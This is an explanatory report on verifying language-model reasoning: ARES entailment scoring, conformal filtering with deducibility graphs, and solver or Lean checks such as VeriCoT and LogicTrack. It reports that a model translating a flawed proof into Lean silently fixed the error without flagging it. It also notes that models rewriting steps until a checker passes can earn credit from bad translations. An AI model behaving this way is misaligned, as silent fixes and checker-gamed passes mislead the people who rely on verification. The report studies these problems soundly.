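ARES checks each claim in order against the base claims and the derived claims it has kept so far. A good entailment model would give steps 1 and 2 a score of 1 and the miscopied fraction a score of 0, so ARES would drop the fraction. Steps 4 and 5 would then have no support. The method doesn't need premise links, because ARES gives the entailment model every claim it has kept.

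ARES gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 and keeps it as a premise for later steps with a probability equal to that score. It repeats the whole pass many times, so a claim that always scores 0.8 is kept in about 80% of the passes. Each claim's final score is the average of its scores over all passes.

Suppose the base claims are certain and step 1 scores 0.9. Step 2 scores 0.95 if ARES has kept step 1, and 0.1 if it hasn't. The final score of step 2 is then

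0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865

There are four possible sets of kept steps:

| Steps kept | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.855 |
| 1 only | 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 2 only | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.090 |

If step 3 scores 0.96 when both earlier steps are present and 0 otherwise, its final score is 0.96 times the chance that both are present, or 0.96 × 0.855 = 0.82. The final scores of steps 1 and 2 alone aren't enough to calculate that chance. Multiplying them gives 0.9 × 0.865 = 0.78, which is too low because step 2 survives mostly in the passes where step 1 does.

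### The general formula

Let aᵢ be 1 if ARES keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it. Each base claim has a given probability pᵢ of being sound, so the probability of a particular selection of the n base claims is

Pr[a₁, …, aₙ] = ∏ᵢ pᵢ^(aᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − aᵢ)

(The formula as printed in the paper has the same exponent in both places. That would give a dropped claim a factor of 1 instead of 1 − pᵢ, so it is evidently a slip.)

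Now write E for the entailment model and C(a) for the claims that a selection keeps. Each derived claim extends the selection by one place:

Pr[a₁, …, aₙ₊ₖ] = Pr[a₁, …, aₙ₊ₖ₋₁] × E(C(a), Cₙ₊ₖ) if ARES keeps claim n + k

Pr[a₁, …, aₙ₊ₖ] = Pr[a₁, …, aₙ₊ₖ₋₁] × (1 − E(C(a), Cₙ₊ₖ)) if ARES drops it

The exact score of the k-th derived claim, which You and colleagues call its *entailment stability*, is the average entailment score over all selections of the claims before it:

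τₖ = Σₐ E(C(a), Cₙ₊ₖ) · Pr[a]

The sum has 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ terms. For step 5 of the fraction problem, which has two base claims, that is only 64. For the last step of a fifty-step chain with fifty base claims, it is 2⁹⁹, and nobody can add up that many terms. ARES therefore estimates the sum by sampling:

1. Keep each base claim i with probability pᵢ.
2. Have the entailment model score the next derived claim against the claims kept so far, and record the score.
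3. Keep that claim with a probability equal to its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the chain.
5. After N passes, average the recorded scores for each claim.

### How many passes are enough?

The theorem rests on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If we average N independent numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that the average is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). A chain has m derived claims, so the chance that at least one of their averages is off by that much is at most m times as large. Requiring this to be no more than δ, and solving for N, gives

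N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

With that many passes, every score is within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten derived claims and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is log(200)/0.02, or 265 passes. The number grows slowly with chain length because m is inside the logarithm, so fifty claims need only 346. Halving ε to 0.05 quadruples the number for ten claims, to 1,060.

In practice, ARES makes far fewer calls to the entailment model than these theoretical numbers, because many passes keep the same claims and a program can reuse the earlier score. You et al. needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number, depending on the dataset. If the entailment model returned only 0 or 1, and ARES kept every base claim, all the passes would be identical, so one would be enough.

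The theorem compares the estimate with τₖ, which is computed from the entailment model's own scores. If the entailment model rated everything "very likely", every τₖ would be 1, the estimates would match, and every error in the chain would pass. The guarantee therefore covers random sampling error but not errors in the entailment model's scores. You and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated entailment model can make the scores unreliable, although their title refers to "soundness guarantees".

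The entailment model's mistakes can also spread. If it wrongly rejects a sound step, later steps lose a premise they need and may score badly too. Scores slightly below 1 also compound, as they do in a product of step scores. If each step scores 0.95 when the step before it is present and 0 when it isn't, the fiftieth step has a final score of 0.08, even if the whole chain is sound. A cutoff that suits short chains would therefore reject the end of a long one. An entailment model that scores clear steps at 1.0 avoids this.

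Dropping base claims at random has a similar effect. In their main experiments, You et al. kept each base claim with probability 0.95, so a step that needs ten of them had all ten in only about 60% of passes. In a later test, keeping all the base claims worked better with graded scores and saved computation.

A high ARES score also doesn't show that the model's own inference was valid. If the model had written x = 14 after the faulty equation, ARES would have dropped that equation and scored x = 14 against the question. The question does entail x = 14, so a strong enough entailment model would accept the claim.

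### Where ARES helps and where it doesn't

You et al. built a dataset called ClaimTrees to test whether verifiers catch propagated errors. Its base claims are rules about abstract symbols, such as a rule for deriving DG from AZ. Each faulty chain uses one rule that isn't among the base claims, which makes that step and every later one unsound, even if the later steps apply real rules correctly. One chain uses a non-existent rule to get from AZ to SG, then a real one to get from SG to C6. A language model judging the whole chain at once rejected the first of these steps but gave the second a score of 1.00, while ARES gave both 0.00.

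They also used three other datasets. PRMBench contains correct mathematical solutions and versions with inserted errors, DeltaBench contains long reasoning chains from language models, and CaptainCookRecipes contains cooking instructions with an ingredient missing. They measured performance by *macro-F1*, on which a perfect verifier scores 1. An F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors that a verifier flags. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unsound and sound steps, so that the more common kind of step doesn't dominate.

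| Dataset | Entailment model | ARES | Judge of whole chain | All earlier claims as premises | Base claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees | GPT-4o-mini | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.491 | 0.619 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.530 | 0.428 | 0.589 |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.699 | 0.594 |
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.596 | 0.484 |
| ClaimTrees | Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.521 |
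| CaptainCookRecipes | Qwen3-4B | 0.517 | 0.366 | 0.384 | 0.367 |
| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.579 |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.530 |

ARES does best on ClaimTrees, and its lead grows with the length of the chain. On five-step chains, ARES scored 0.873 with all base claims kept, and the judge of the whole chain scored 0.803. On fifty-step chains, ARES scored 0.890 and the judge scored 0.385.

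ARES's results on more natural reasoning are much weaker. On PRMBench, it did no better than having GPT-4o-mini judge the whole chain, and with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it did worse. On DeltaBench, it beat a check against all earlier claims, but by less than the variation between test runs. With Qwen3-4B, an older method that compares claims in pairs also beat it on the recipes, scoring 0.601. ARES came first in four of the eight settings, though the paper reports five and describes it as the best on PRMBench with GPT-4o-mini.

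You et al. offer two explanations. First, errors propagate less in naturally occurring chains, and annotators don't always label the ones that do, so a method designed for propagated errors has less to gain. Second, Qwen3-4B often classified the next claim as entailed when it wasn't, which more sampling can't correct. They saw the same pattern when they replaced the entailment model with a PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. ARES raised the PRM's score from 0.594 to 0.733 on ten-step ClaimTrees chains, but on PRMBench the PRM scored slightly higher without ARES (0.749) than with it (0.736).

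In another test, each method had to pick the correct solution from a PRMBench pair made up of an original solution and a version with errors. With only the last step's score, ARES picked correctly 66% of the time, while no other method exceeded 31%. Random choice would be correct 50% of the time, so the other methods' low figures may partly reflect ties, where both last steps got the same score. With the average score of all steps, ARES picked correctly 73% of the time, but the check against all earlier claims reached 79%.

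The researchers turned scores into verdicts using the cutoff that gave the best macro-F1 on labelled examples. The theorem gives no guarantee about how often a step scoring above that cutoff is wrong.

### Why deleting claims one by one breaks an argument

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical technique that turns a score into a decision rule with a known error rate. It tests the score on examples with known answers and uses the results to set the cutoff. A crude score only makes the rule more cautious.

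Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied conformal prediction to language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They split an answer into claims, score each one and delete those below a cutoff. They set the cutoff so that all the remaining claims are true in, say, 90% of answers. Their method judges each claim separately, which is reasonable for a biography because a person's date of birth doesn't depend on which books they wrote.

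Deleting a claim from an argument can leave later claims without support. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the annual interest rate on an investment that grows from $1,000 to $1,225 in three years. The claim-by-claim filter deleted the compound interest formula but kept three sentences that explain the letters "in the formula", followed by the substitution of numbers into it. The remaining claims are true, but a reader has to guess which formula they refer to.

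Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. An ordered list of claims is *coherently factual* if each claim is deducible from the claims before it, the question and accepted facts. They leave "deducible" undefined because a professional mathematician will accept larger steps than a schoolchild. They also don't require the claims to be relevant, so a list of true claims that never answers the question would qualify.

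### Deducibility graphs

The filter needs premise links to apply this standard. In a *deducibility graph*, these links are arrows between nodes, with one node for each claim. An ideal graph has an extra node that represents the question and all accepted facts. All sound claims, and only those, can be traced back to this node. An ideal graph would therefore be enough to filter the claims, but drawing one requires knowing which claims are sound.

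The researchers settle for an *approximate* deducibility graph, which has no such node and may have some unnecessary arrows. It shows what each claim relies on but not whether the claim is right. Call a claim's direct and indirect premises its *ancestors*, and consider any set of claims that includes all its members' ancestors. The graph has to meet two conditions:

- If the set is coherently factual in some order, it is coherently factual in every order that follows the arrows.
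- If the set isn't coherently factual in any order, adding more claims can't make it so.

GPT-4o drew the graphs from numbered lists of claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked the first ten graphs and found that all ten met both conditions, compared with four of ten graphs by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. When Llama produced a graph with a loop, the researchers replaced the graph with a chain in which each claim relies on the one before.

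Each claim also needs a risk score. The researchers had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many of those answers supported the claim. The risk ranges from 0 if all five support it to 1 if none do. A second version of the score averages the claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it.

The filter then raises a risk limit from zero. At each limit, it selects the claims with a risk no higher than the limit and removes any claim whose ancestors aren't all present. Suppose the five steps of the faulty fraction chain have risks of 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 0.6. (These are invented figures, in which a few of the other answers also happened to reach x = 5.)

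| Risk limit | Steps within the limit | Steps kept | Coherently factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | No |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | No |

At a limit of 0.6, a claim-by-claim filter would have kept x = 5 with no derivation. The graph removes it because steps 3 and 4 are missing. The first error passes the filter at a limit of 0.8, so this chain has a *tolerable risk* r of 0.8, and any lower limit gives an error-free result.

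### Setting the limit with 50 solved problems

A new answer has no labels, so its r is unknown. Conformal prediction sets a limit for it using answers that people have already checked. Rubin-Toles and colleagues used 50 such answers. For each one, they found r and calculated the score 1 − r, which is high when an answer needs strict filtering. The fraction chain would score 0.2.

Let n be the number of checked answers and α the error rate that the user will accept. The threshold q is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With n = 50 and α = 0.1, 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so q is the 46th smallest score. The filter then applies the highest risk limit below 1 − q to each new answer. If q were 0.35, the limit would have to be below 0.65, and the filter would keep steps 1 and 2 of the fraction chain.

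Only four of the 50 checked answers need stricter filtering than this, assuming no two scores are equal. That is 8%, not 10%, and the difference allows for the new answer. The argument requires the 51 problems to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new answer's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51. The chance that it is among the lowest 46 is 46/51, or 0.902. The 45th smallest score would have given only 45/51, or 0.882, which falls short of the target. (Scores based on five samples often tie, but adding a little random noise separates them.)

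The theorem states the result as a range:

1 − α ≤ P(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Here that means between 0.90 and about 0.92. The lower limit holds however bad the graphs are, as long as the labels on the checked answers are right. A bad graph may make the filter delete too much, but the calibration accounts for its failures. The upper limit, which shows that the filter isn't needlessly strict, requires graphs that meet the two conditions. It also assumes that every unfiltered answer contains an error, though it holds approximately if errors are more common than α.

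### What the 90% refers to

A 90% guarantee means that, averaged over problems, nine in ten filtered answers contain no errors. It doesn't mean that 90% of the claims are right, or that each answer has a 90% chance of being sound. Suppose 80% of the problems are easy and 20% are hard, and the filtered answers are error-free for 98% of the easy problems and 58% of the hard ones. The average is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds. But someone who brings only hard problems will find errors in 42% of the answers.

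The average is also over possible sets of 50 checked answers. A developer calibrates only once and may draw an unusually easy set. If the problems are independent and no scores tie, a standard calculation shows that about one calibration set in nine will give a long-run success rate below 85%. A larger set reduces this risk.

Exchangeability can easily fail in practice. If a developer calibrates on school algebra but users ask about geometry, or if a new version of the model writes the answers, the theorem no longer applies. Corrections to step scores also became less reliable when researchers applied them to harder problems.

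A filter could also satisfy the theorem by deleting everything, since an empty answer contains no errors. To judge a filter, we therefore also need to know how much it keeps.

### Results on MATH and FELM

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested their filter on GPT-4's answers to MATH problems. When 90% of the filtered answers were coherently factual, the filter kept about 80% of the claims ("80% or more" in the abstract, "close to 80%" in the body). When 85% were coherently factual, it kept nearly 90% of the claims. The version of the risk score that accounts for dependent claims did best at strict targets, and kept at least 40% of the claims even when almost no errors were allowed through.

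They compared the graph-based method with three alternatives. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which ignores the graph, missed the target for coherent factuality. Running that filter first and then removing unsupported claims gave coherent answers, but it was stricter than the user had asked for, so it kept fewer claims at a given setting. Replacing the graph with a simple chain also lost more claims at most settings, because one doubtful claim then removes every claim after it.

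For claim-level labels, annotators judged each claim on the assumption that its ancestors were true, and the researchers used the graph to work out which sets of claims were sound. For set-level labels, which are better but take more work, annotators judged whole sets of claims without the graph. On MATH, the researchers calibrated with claim-level labels and tested with set-level ones, and the success rate stayed within the theoretical limits. The evidence from FELM, a collection of word problems, is weaker. The researchers had only claim-level labels there and found some departure from the target, which they attribute to those labels or to faulty graphs. The simple chain also did better on FELM than on MATH, perhaps because word problems have more linear solutions.

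Filtered answers are often incomplete. At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free answers on MATH contained a correct final answer, the same share as with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter. In one example, the filter kept the algebra up to (2x − 11)(5) ≥ 0 and deleted the correct conclusion that the smallest x is 11/2.

Still, a coherent fragment can be a useful starting point. The researchers gave GPT the filtered answers and had it fill in the gaps. Without any filtered text, 28% of its answers contained an error. The error rate was 10% with coherent fragments made at α = 0.05, compared with 26% with fragments from the claim-by-claim filter. At α = 0.10, the rates were closer, at about 11% and 17%. Coherent answers also seemed easier to check. When GPT-4o looked for errors, it raised false alarms on 17% of the coherent answers and 32% of those from the claim-by-claim filter.

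GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long answers with many claims, the answers that most need checking. For biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops, because one fact about a person's life seldom follows from another.

### Choosing whole answers instead of cutting them up

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, avoid incomplete answers by keeping or discarding each answer whole. They sample several answers, discard those that score below a cutoff set by conformal calibration, and pick at random from the rest, with some chance of declining to answer.

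Each claim is scored on the assumption that the earlier claims are right, and an answer's score is the product of its claims' scores. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, a cutoff of 1 − α would be enough for the guarantee. They rarely are, so Emmenegger and colleagues use labelled answers to find the cutoff.

Declining to answer always counts as error-free and starts with a fixed weight, 0.1 in the experiments. The sampled answers split the other 0.9 equally. Suppose 8 of 20 sampled answers pass the cutoff, and 2 of those 8 contain an error. The remaining weight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 8/20 = 0.46. The chance of declining is 0.1/0.46, or 22%, and the chance of giving a faulty answer is (0.9 × 2/20)/0.46, or 20%. If only one answer passes, the chance of declining rises to 69%, and if none does, the method always declines. The procedure chooses the lowest cutoff that keeps the average chance of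 a faulty answer below α, after a small correction for the new problem and an adjustment because raising the cutoff can remove good answers before faulty ones.

Like the filter's guarantee, this one holds on average over exchangeable problems. It also counts refusals as successes, so if the method declines half the time at α = 0.1, up to a fifth of the answers it gives may contain an error.

In tests on MATH, Emmenegger and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to write the answers, GPT-4o to score the claims and GPT-5.4 to label them. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter left very many answers incomplete once the target reached 60% error-free answers. With the new method, the share of complete answers among those it gave rose with the target. On biographies, the LLM judge rated a heavily cut answer above a refusal, so the older filter did better when refusals counted. The researchers didn't compare their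 method with coherent filtering, so it is unclear which works better for mathematics. Calibrating the new method also takes much more labelled data, and the tests used 20 labelled answers to each of 450 problems. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of GPT-5.4's labels.

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, build the deducibility graph as the model writes and have the model try a different continuation when a step fails a check. They report 91.7% validity on a set of physics problems, but their tables give different accuracies for the full system on MATH, so these results need independent confirmation. Emmenegger and colleagues cite separate work that calibrates decisions about when a model should stop reasoning or to reject an agent's course of action.

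### ARES and coherent filtering compared

| | ARES | Coherent filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of the theorem | Independent passes; nothing about the entailment model's accuracy | Exchangeable problems and correct labels |
| Promise | All scores in a chain are within ε of their exact values, with probability at least 1 − δ | At least 1 − α of filtered answers contain no error, on average |
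| Cost | Up to 265 entailment calls per step for a ten-step chain, usually far fewer | 50 labelled answers, then eight model calls per answer, plus the deleted claims |

ARES works on a single chain, needs no labelled data, and leaves the text unchanged. But its statistical guarantee, that a score is within 0.1 of what the entailment model would give after infinitely many passes, is useful only if the entailment model is good. Someone still has to label examples to find out how often steps above a certain score are wrong, as You and colleagues did to choose a cutoff in their experiments.

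Coherent filtering offers a guarantee closer to what a reader wants, an answer without errors, and it uses human labels to calibrate that guarantee. The model calls cost less than $5 for the 50 calibration answers and less than $0.10 for each new one. Labelling takes more work. In the worst case, annotators would have to judge every possible subset of an answer's claims, although a simpler form of labelling needs only one judgement per claim. A company that handles thousands of similar homework problems could reasonably pay for this, but a researcher with one unusual proof has no set of exchangeable problems to calibrate on.

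The two methods could be combined, because conformal calibration accepts any risk score. A developer could use one minus the ARES score in place of the count over five sampled answers, and the calibration would then supply the error rate that ARES lacks. A better risk score should let the filter keep more of each answer, though it wouldn't strengthen the guarantee.

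## Can a step be checked by a logic solver or proof assistant?

ARES and coherent filtering both use a language model to judge whether a claim is supported. A logic solver or proof assistant can determine by exact rules whether one claim follows from others, but only if the claims are written in a formal language, where every symbol has a fixed meaning. A language model usually translates the claims from ordinary language into the formal one, a process called *autoformalisation*.

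Two kinds of program can then check the step. A *satisfiability solver* takes a set of formulas and either finds a situation where all are true or shows that none exists. A *proof assistant* such as Lean checks a proof that a person or a model has already written in its language.

### Looking for a contradiction

Take a short syllogism: every metal conducts electricity, this wire is metal, so this wire conducts electricity. In logical notation, with ∀x for "for every x" and an arrow for "if … then", it becomes:

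∀x (Metal(x) → Conducts(x))
Metal(wire)
Therefore: Conducts(wire)

To test the conclusion, a program adds its *negation*, "this wire does not conduct", to the premises and uses the solver to check whether all three can be true together. They can't, because the wire must conduct if both premises are true. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that the premises entail the conclusion.

Now suppose a model writes that every metal conducts electricity, this wire is copper, so this wire conducts electricity. Most readers would accept that. Here is the test in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers that also handle arithmetic:

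```
(declare-sort Thing 0)
(declare-const wire Thing)
(declare-fun copper (Thing) Bool)
(declare-fun metal (Thing) Bool)
(declare-fun conducts (Thing) Bool)
(assert (forall ((x Thing)) (=> (metal x) (conducts x))))
(assert (copper wire))
(assert (not (conducts wire)))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "sat" because all three assertions hold if the wire is copper, isn't metal and doesn't conduct. The words "copper" and "metal" are only labels here, and no premise connects them. If we add the everyday premise that copper is a metal, the solver returns "unsat" and the step passes.

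If a step fails this test, the program runs a second test with the conclusion in place of its negation to check whether the premises contradict the step.

| Premises with negated conclusion | Premises with conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Consistent | The step follows |
| Consistent | Contradictory | The premises refute the step |
| Consistent | Consistent | The premises don't settle it |
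| Contradictory | Contradictory | The premises contradict each other |

In the case shown in the last row, a program that runs only the first test can accept a wrong step. Step 4 of the faulty fraction chain derives 5x = 9x − 20 from x/(3x − 7) = 3/5. If x can be any number, the solver finds x = 21/4, which satisfies the premise but not the conclusion, so the step correctly fails. But a translator might reasonably declare x a whole number, since it is a numerator. No whole number satisfies the miscopied premise, so the premise and the negated conclusion cannot both be true, and the step passes the first test despite the miscalculation. The program can avoid this by also checking that the premises are consistent on their own.

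### Supplying the missing premise

Most written reasoning leaves out everyday premises like "copper is a metal". *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to look for them. The method translates each step of a finished chain of thought into a formula in turn and tests it against the formulas accepted so far. If those formulas neither entail nor contradict the step, the model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The method translates these too, discards any that conflict with the formulas already accepted, and repeats the test.

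A step that fails gets one of three labels. It is a *contradiction* if the accepted formulas refute it, *ungrounded* if no suitable premises entail it, and *untranslatable* if the model can't express it in the formal language.

In Feng and colleagues' worked example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The chain states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This follows from his birth year only once the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Feng and colleagues write that "at most 15" would be a contradiction. By their own definitions it should be ungrounded, because someone who is at most 18 could still be 15 or younger. The distinction helps when repairing the chain, since an ungrounded step may only need another premise.

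They tested the method on chains by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Questions | Chains that passed | Passed without generated premises | Right answers among passing chains | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (invented facts and rules) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Almost no chains pass without the generated premises. Even with them, the method rejected about five in six of the tax-law chains that had reached the right answer. Some of those chains may have been badly argued, and the translator may have failed on others, but the pass rates don't distinguish between these causes. When the model could revise rejected chains using the method's feedback, the pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. The share of right answers hardly changed, and on ProofWriter it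 fell slightly.

A model asked for whatever premise would make a step follow may supply a false one, because a step can follow from a false premise as well as from a true one. Feng and colleagues therefore have a second model judge the premises. It found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, and 87% to 96% of the premises from documents properly supported by their source.

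### Checking a step before the next one exists

VeriCoT can't start until the model has finished its answer, by which time a faulty step may have spoiled everything after it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step as the model writes it:

1. The model writes a step in three parts. The *context* lists the given premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses, the *explanation* states any background knowledge, and the *conclusion* is the new claim.
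2. GPT-4o-mini translates the context and explanation into SMT-LIB assertions, and the conclusion into the claim to test. If the code has syntax errors, it tries again.
3. A solver called Z3 tests whether the assertions contradict the negated conclusion.
4. The program records the result in a log, along with a language model's judgement of the explanation, and calculates a score.
5. If the score is high enough, the conclusion becomes available as a premise. Otherwise, the model gets a short account of the failure and writes the step again.

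In the copper wire example, the answering model would itself have to write "copper is a metal" under "explanation", whereas VeriCoT has a model look for the premise after the step fails.

The score for a step s is a weighted average of two parts:

SBR(s) = λ · R_fidelity + (1 − λ) · R_verify

SBR stands for solver-based backtracking reward. The fidelity part is 1 if the assertions are consistent with each other, come from the given premises, add only acceptable common sense, and don't assume the claim the step is supposed to prove. Otherwise it is 0. The verification part is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation keeps failing. If the solver can't decide, the step gets partial credit, since it may be correct but too hard for the solver.

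The model moves on when the step scores at least 0.8 and the average over all steps is at least 0.5. If the step and all its permitted rewrites fail, LogicTrack accepts the best-scoring attempt so that the model can finish. A completed answer may therefore contain steps that never passed. Readers can identify these steps from the log, but not from the answer alone.

### Results on eight benchmarks

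Hu and colleagues compared seven models with and without LogicTrack on eight benchmarks, including tax law, science questions and artificial logic puzzles. These are the averages, in percent, without and then with LogicTrack:

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with every step verified | Unverified steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 → 81.1 | 19.4 → 27.3 | 62.7 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 → 78.5 | 21.5 → 46.6 | 37.3 → 19.0 |
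| GPT-5-nano | 68.5 → 70.4 | 26.1 → 39.7 | 38.3 → 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 → 56.8 | 9.2 → 32.8 | 41.7 → 18.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6 → 52.8 | 18.4 → 29.8 | 37.9 → 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3 → 70.6 | 16.3 → 35.5 | 47.4 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0 → 75.1 | 23.8 → 41.4 | 42.1 → 26.9 |

(The benchmark-by-benchmark results in the same paper average to somewhat different totals. For GPT-4o-mini they give 74.7% and 81.0% right answers.)

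The large gains are all in verification, and they partly result from the design. The same translator and solver that guided the model during the search also decide whether a step counts as verified. A model that rewrites steps until they pass will therefore score well, and a step that passed because of a bad translation counts as a success. The share of right answers is measured independently of the checker, and it rose by only a few points for most of the models.

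On individual benchmarks, one measure sometimes improved while the other got worse. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions about short passages, GPT-4o-mini's unverified steps fell from 46.3% to 16.1%, but so did its right answers, from 61.9% to 54.6%. Gemini's unverified steps on tax law rose from 55.0% to 68.4%.

Hu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the score separately on tax law: fidelity, for which a language model checks where the premises came from, and the solver. With fidelity alone, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 71.0%, but the share of unverified steps also rose slightly. With the solver alone, accuracy reached 73.2% and the share of unverified steps fell from 32.6% to 15.8%. Adding fidelity to the solver reduced that share to 10.8% without changing accuracy. The fidelity check therefore accounted for much of the improvement in accuracy, although other models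 might behave differently.

### The translation gap

A solver checks only the formulas translated from the model's sentences. If a formula differs in meaning from its sentence, the solver's verdict can be right about the formula without showing whether the model's reasoning is correct.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean code, and it returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Anyone who heard that Lean had verified the proof would think the written argument was correct.

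The model had repaired the mistake without flagging it, as a rewriting model may do when it divides an answer into steps. Requiring only that the code compiles encourages this, because a faithful translation of a bad proof would fail. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish producing a proof that compiles from translating a whole text so that each definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning, which is much harder. A Lean proof of the same theorem therefore checks only the outcome of the written argument.

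They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A lemma in the written paper uses m + 4 derivatives of one function to control m derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker, and its proof uses a slightly different method. Another estimate in the Lean code depends on a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's version. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

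We can't tell from these individual cases how often translation goes wrong. Hu and colleagues give no error rate for GPT-4o-mini's translations, so we can't say how many of LogicTrack's verified steps are sound. VeriCoT's second model scores premises in their ordinary wording, so its scores don't measure the accuracy of the formulas. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a proof about the formulas can't guarantee that the original chain is correct.

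Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in every case. Their theoretical result rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but a sentence about copper wire could still be easy to translate.

Several precautions can narrow the gap. VeriCoT records which words of a step correspond to which part of its formula, so a reader can compare them. In *back-translation*, a model translates the formal version back into ordinary language without seeing the original, and a person or another model then looks for differences. In the polynomial example, the factors would no longer match. But a model comparing the two versions can miss a difference, and the back-translation may be too vague to show the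 detail that changed.

A model can also compare the two versions directly. When Bastounis and colleagues told Astra that they doubted the translation of the Navier–Stokes lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. This was easier than auditing the whole proof because they had told it which lemma to check.

### Formalised and unformalised mathematics

Z3 searches for a refutation automatically, which suits the short inferences in LogicTrack. A Lean proof has to be written out in enough detail for the program to check it. A file with gaps marked by the keyword "sorry" still compiles with a warning, so a complete proof must contain no such gaps and no unapproved extra assumptions. If one line fails, Lean rejects the proof at that line, whereas LogicTrack would eventually continue past a failed step.

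OpenAI has published mathematics with and without this kind of check. In August 2026, it released ten results from Astra, which it described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files for all ten contained no "sorry" placeholders for missing proofs.

On October 6, OpenAI announced a much larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only some of the results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)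 reported that about 42% of the main results had been formalised.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. The error propagated across papers, and OpenAI withdrew all three a day after their release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included repairing proofs and correcting claims.

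The withdrawals illustrate how checking differs between formalised and unformalised results. For a formalised result, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the Lean statement and its definitions express the intended theorem. For an unformalised one, somebody also has to follow the whole argument and look for errors as small as a wrong sign. We can't tell from the withdrawals how much less reliable the unformalised results are, because that would require error counts for both groups. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which are the majority.

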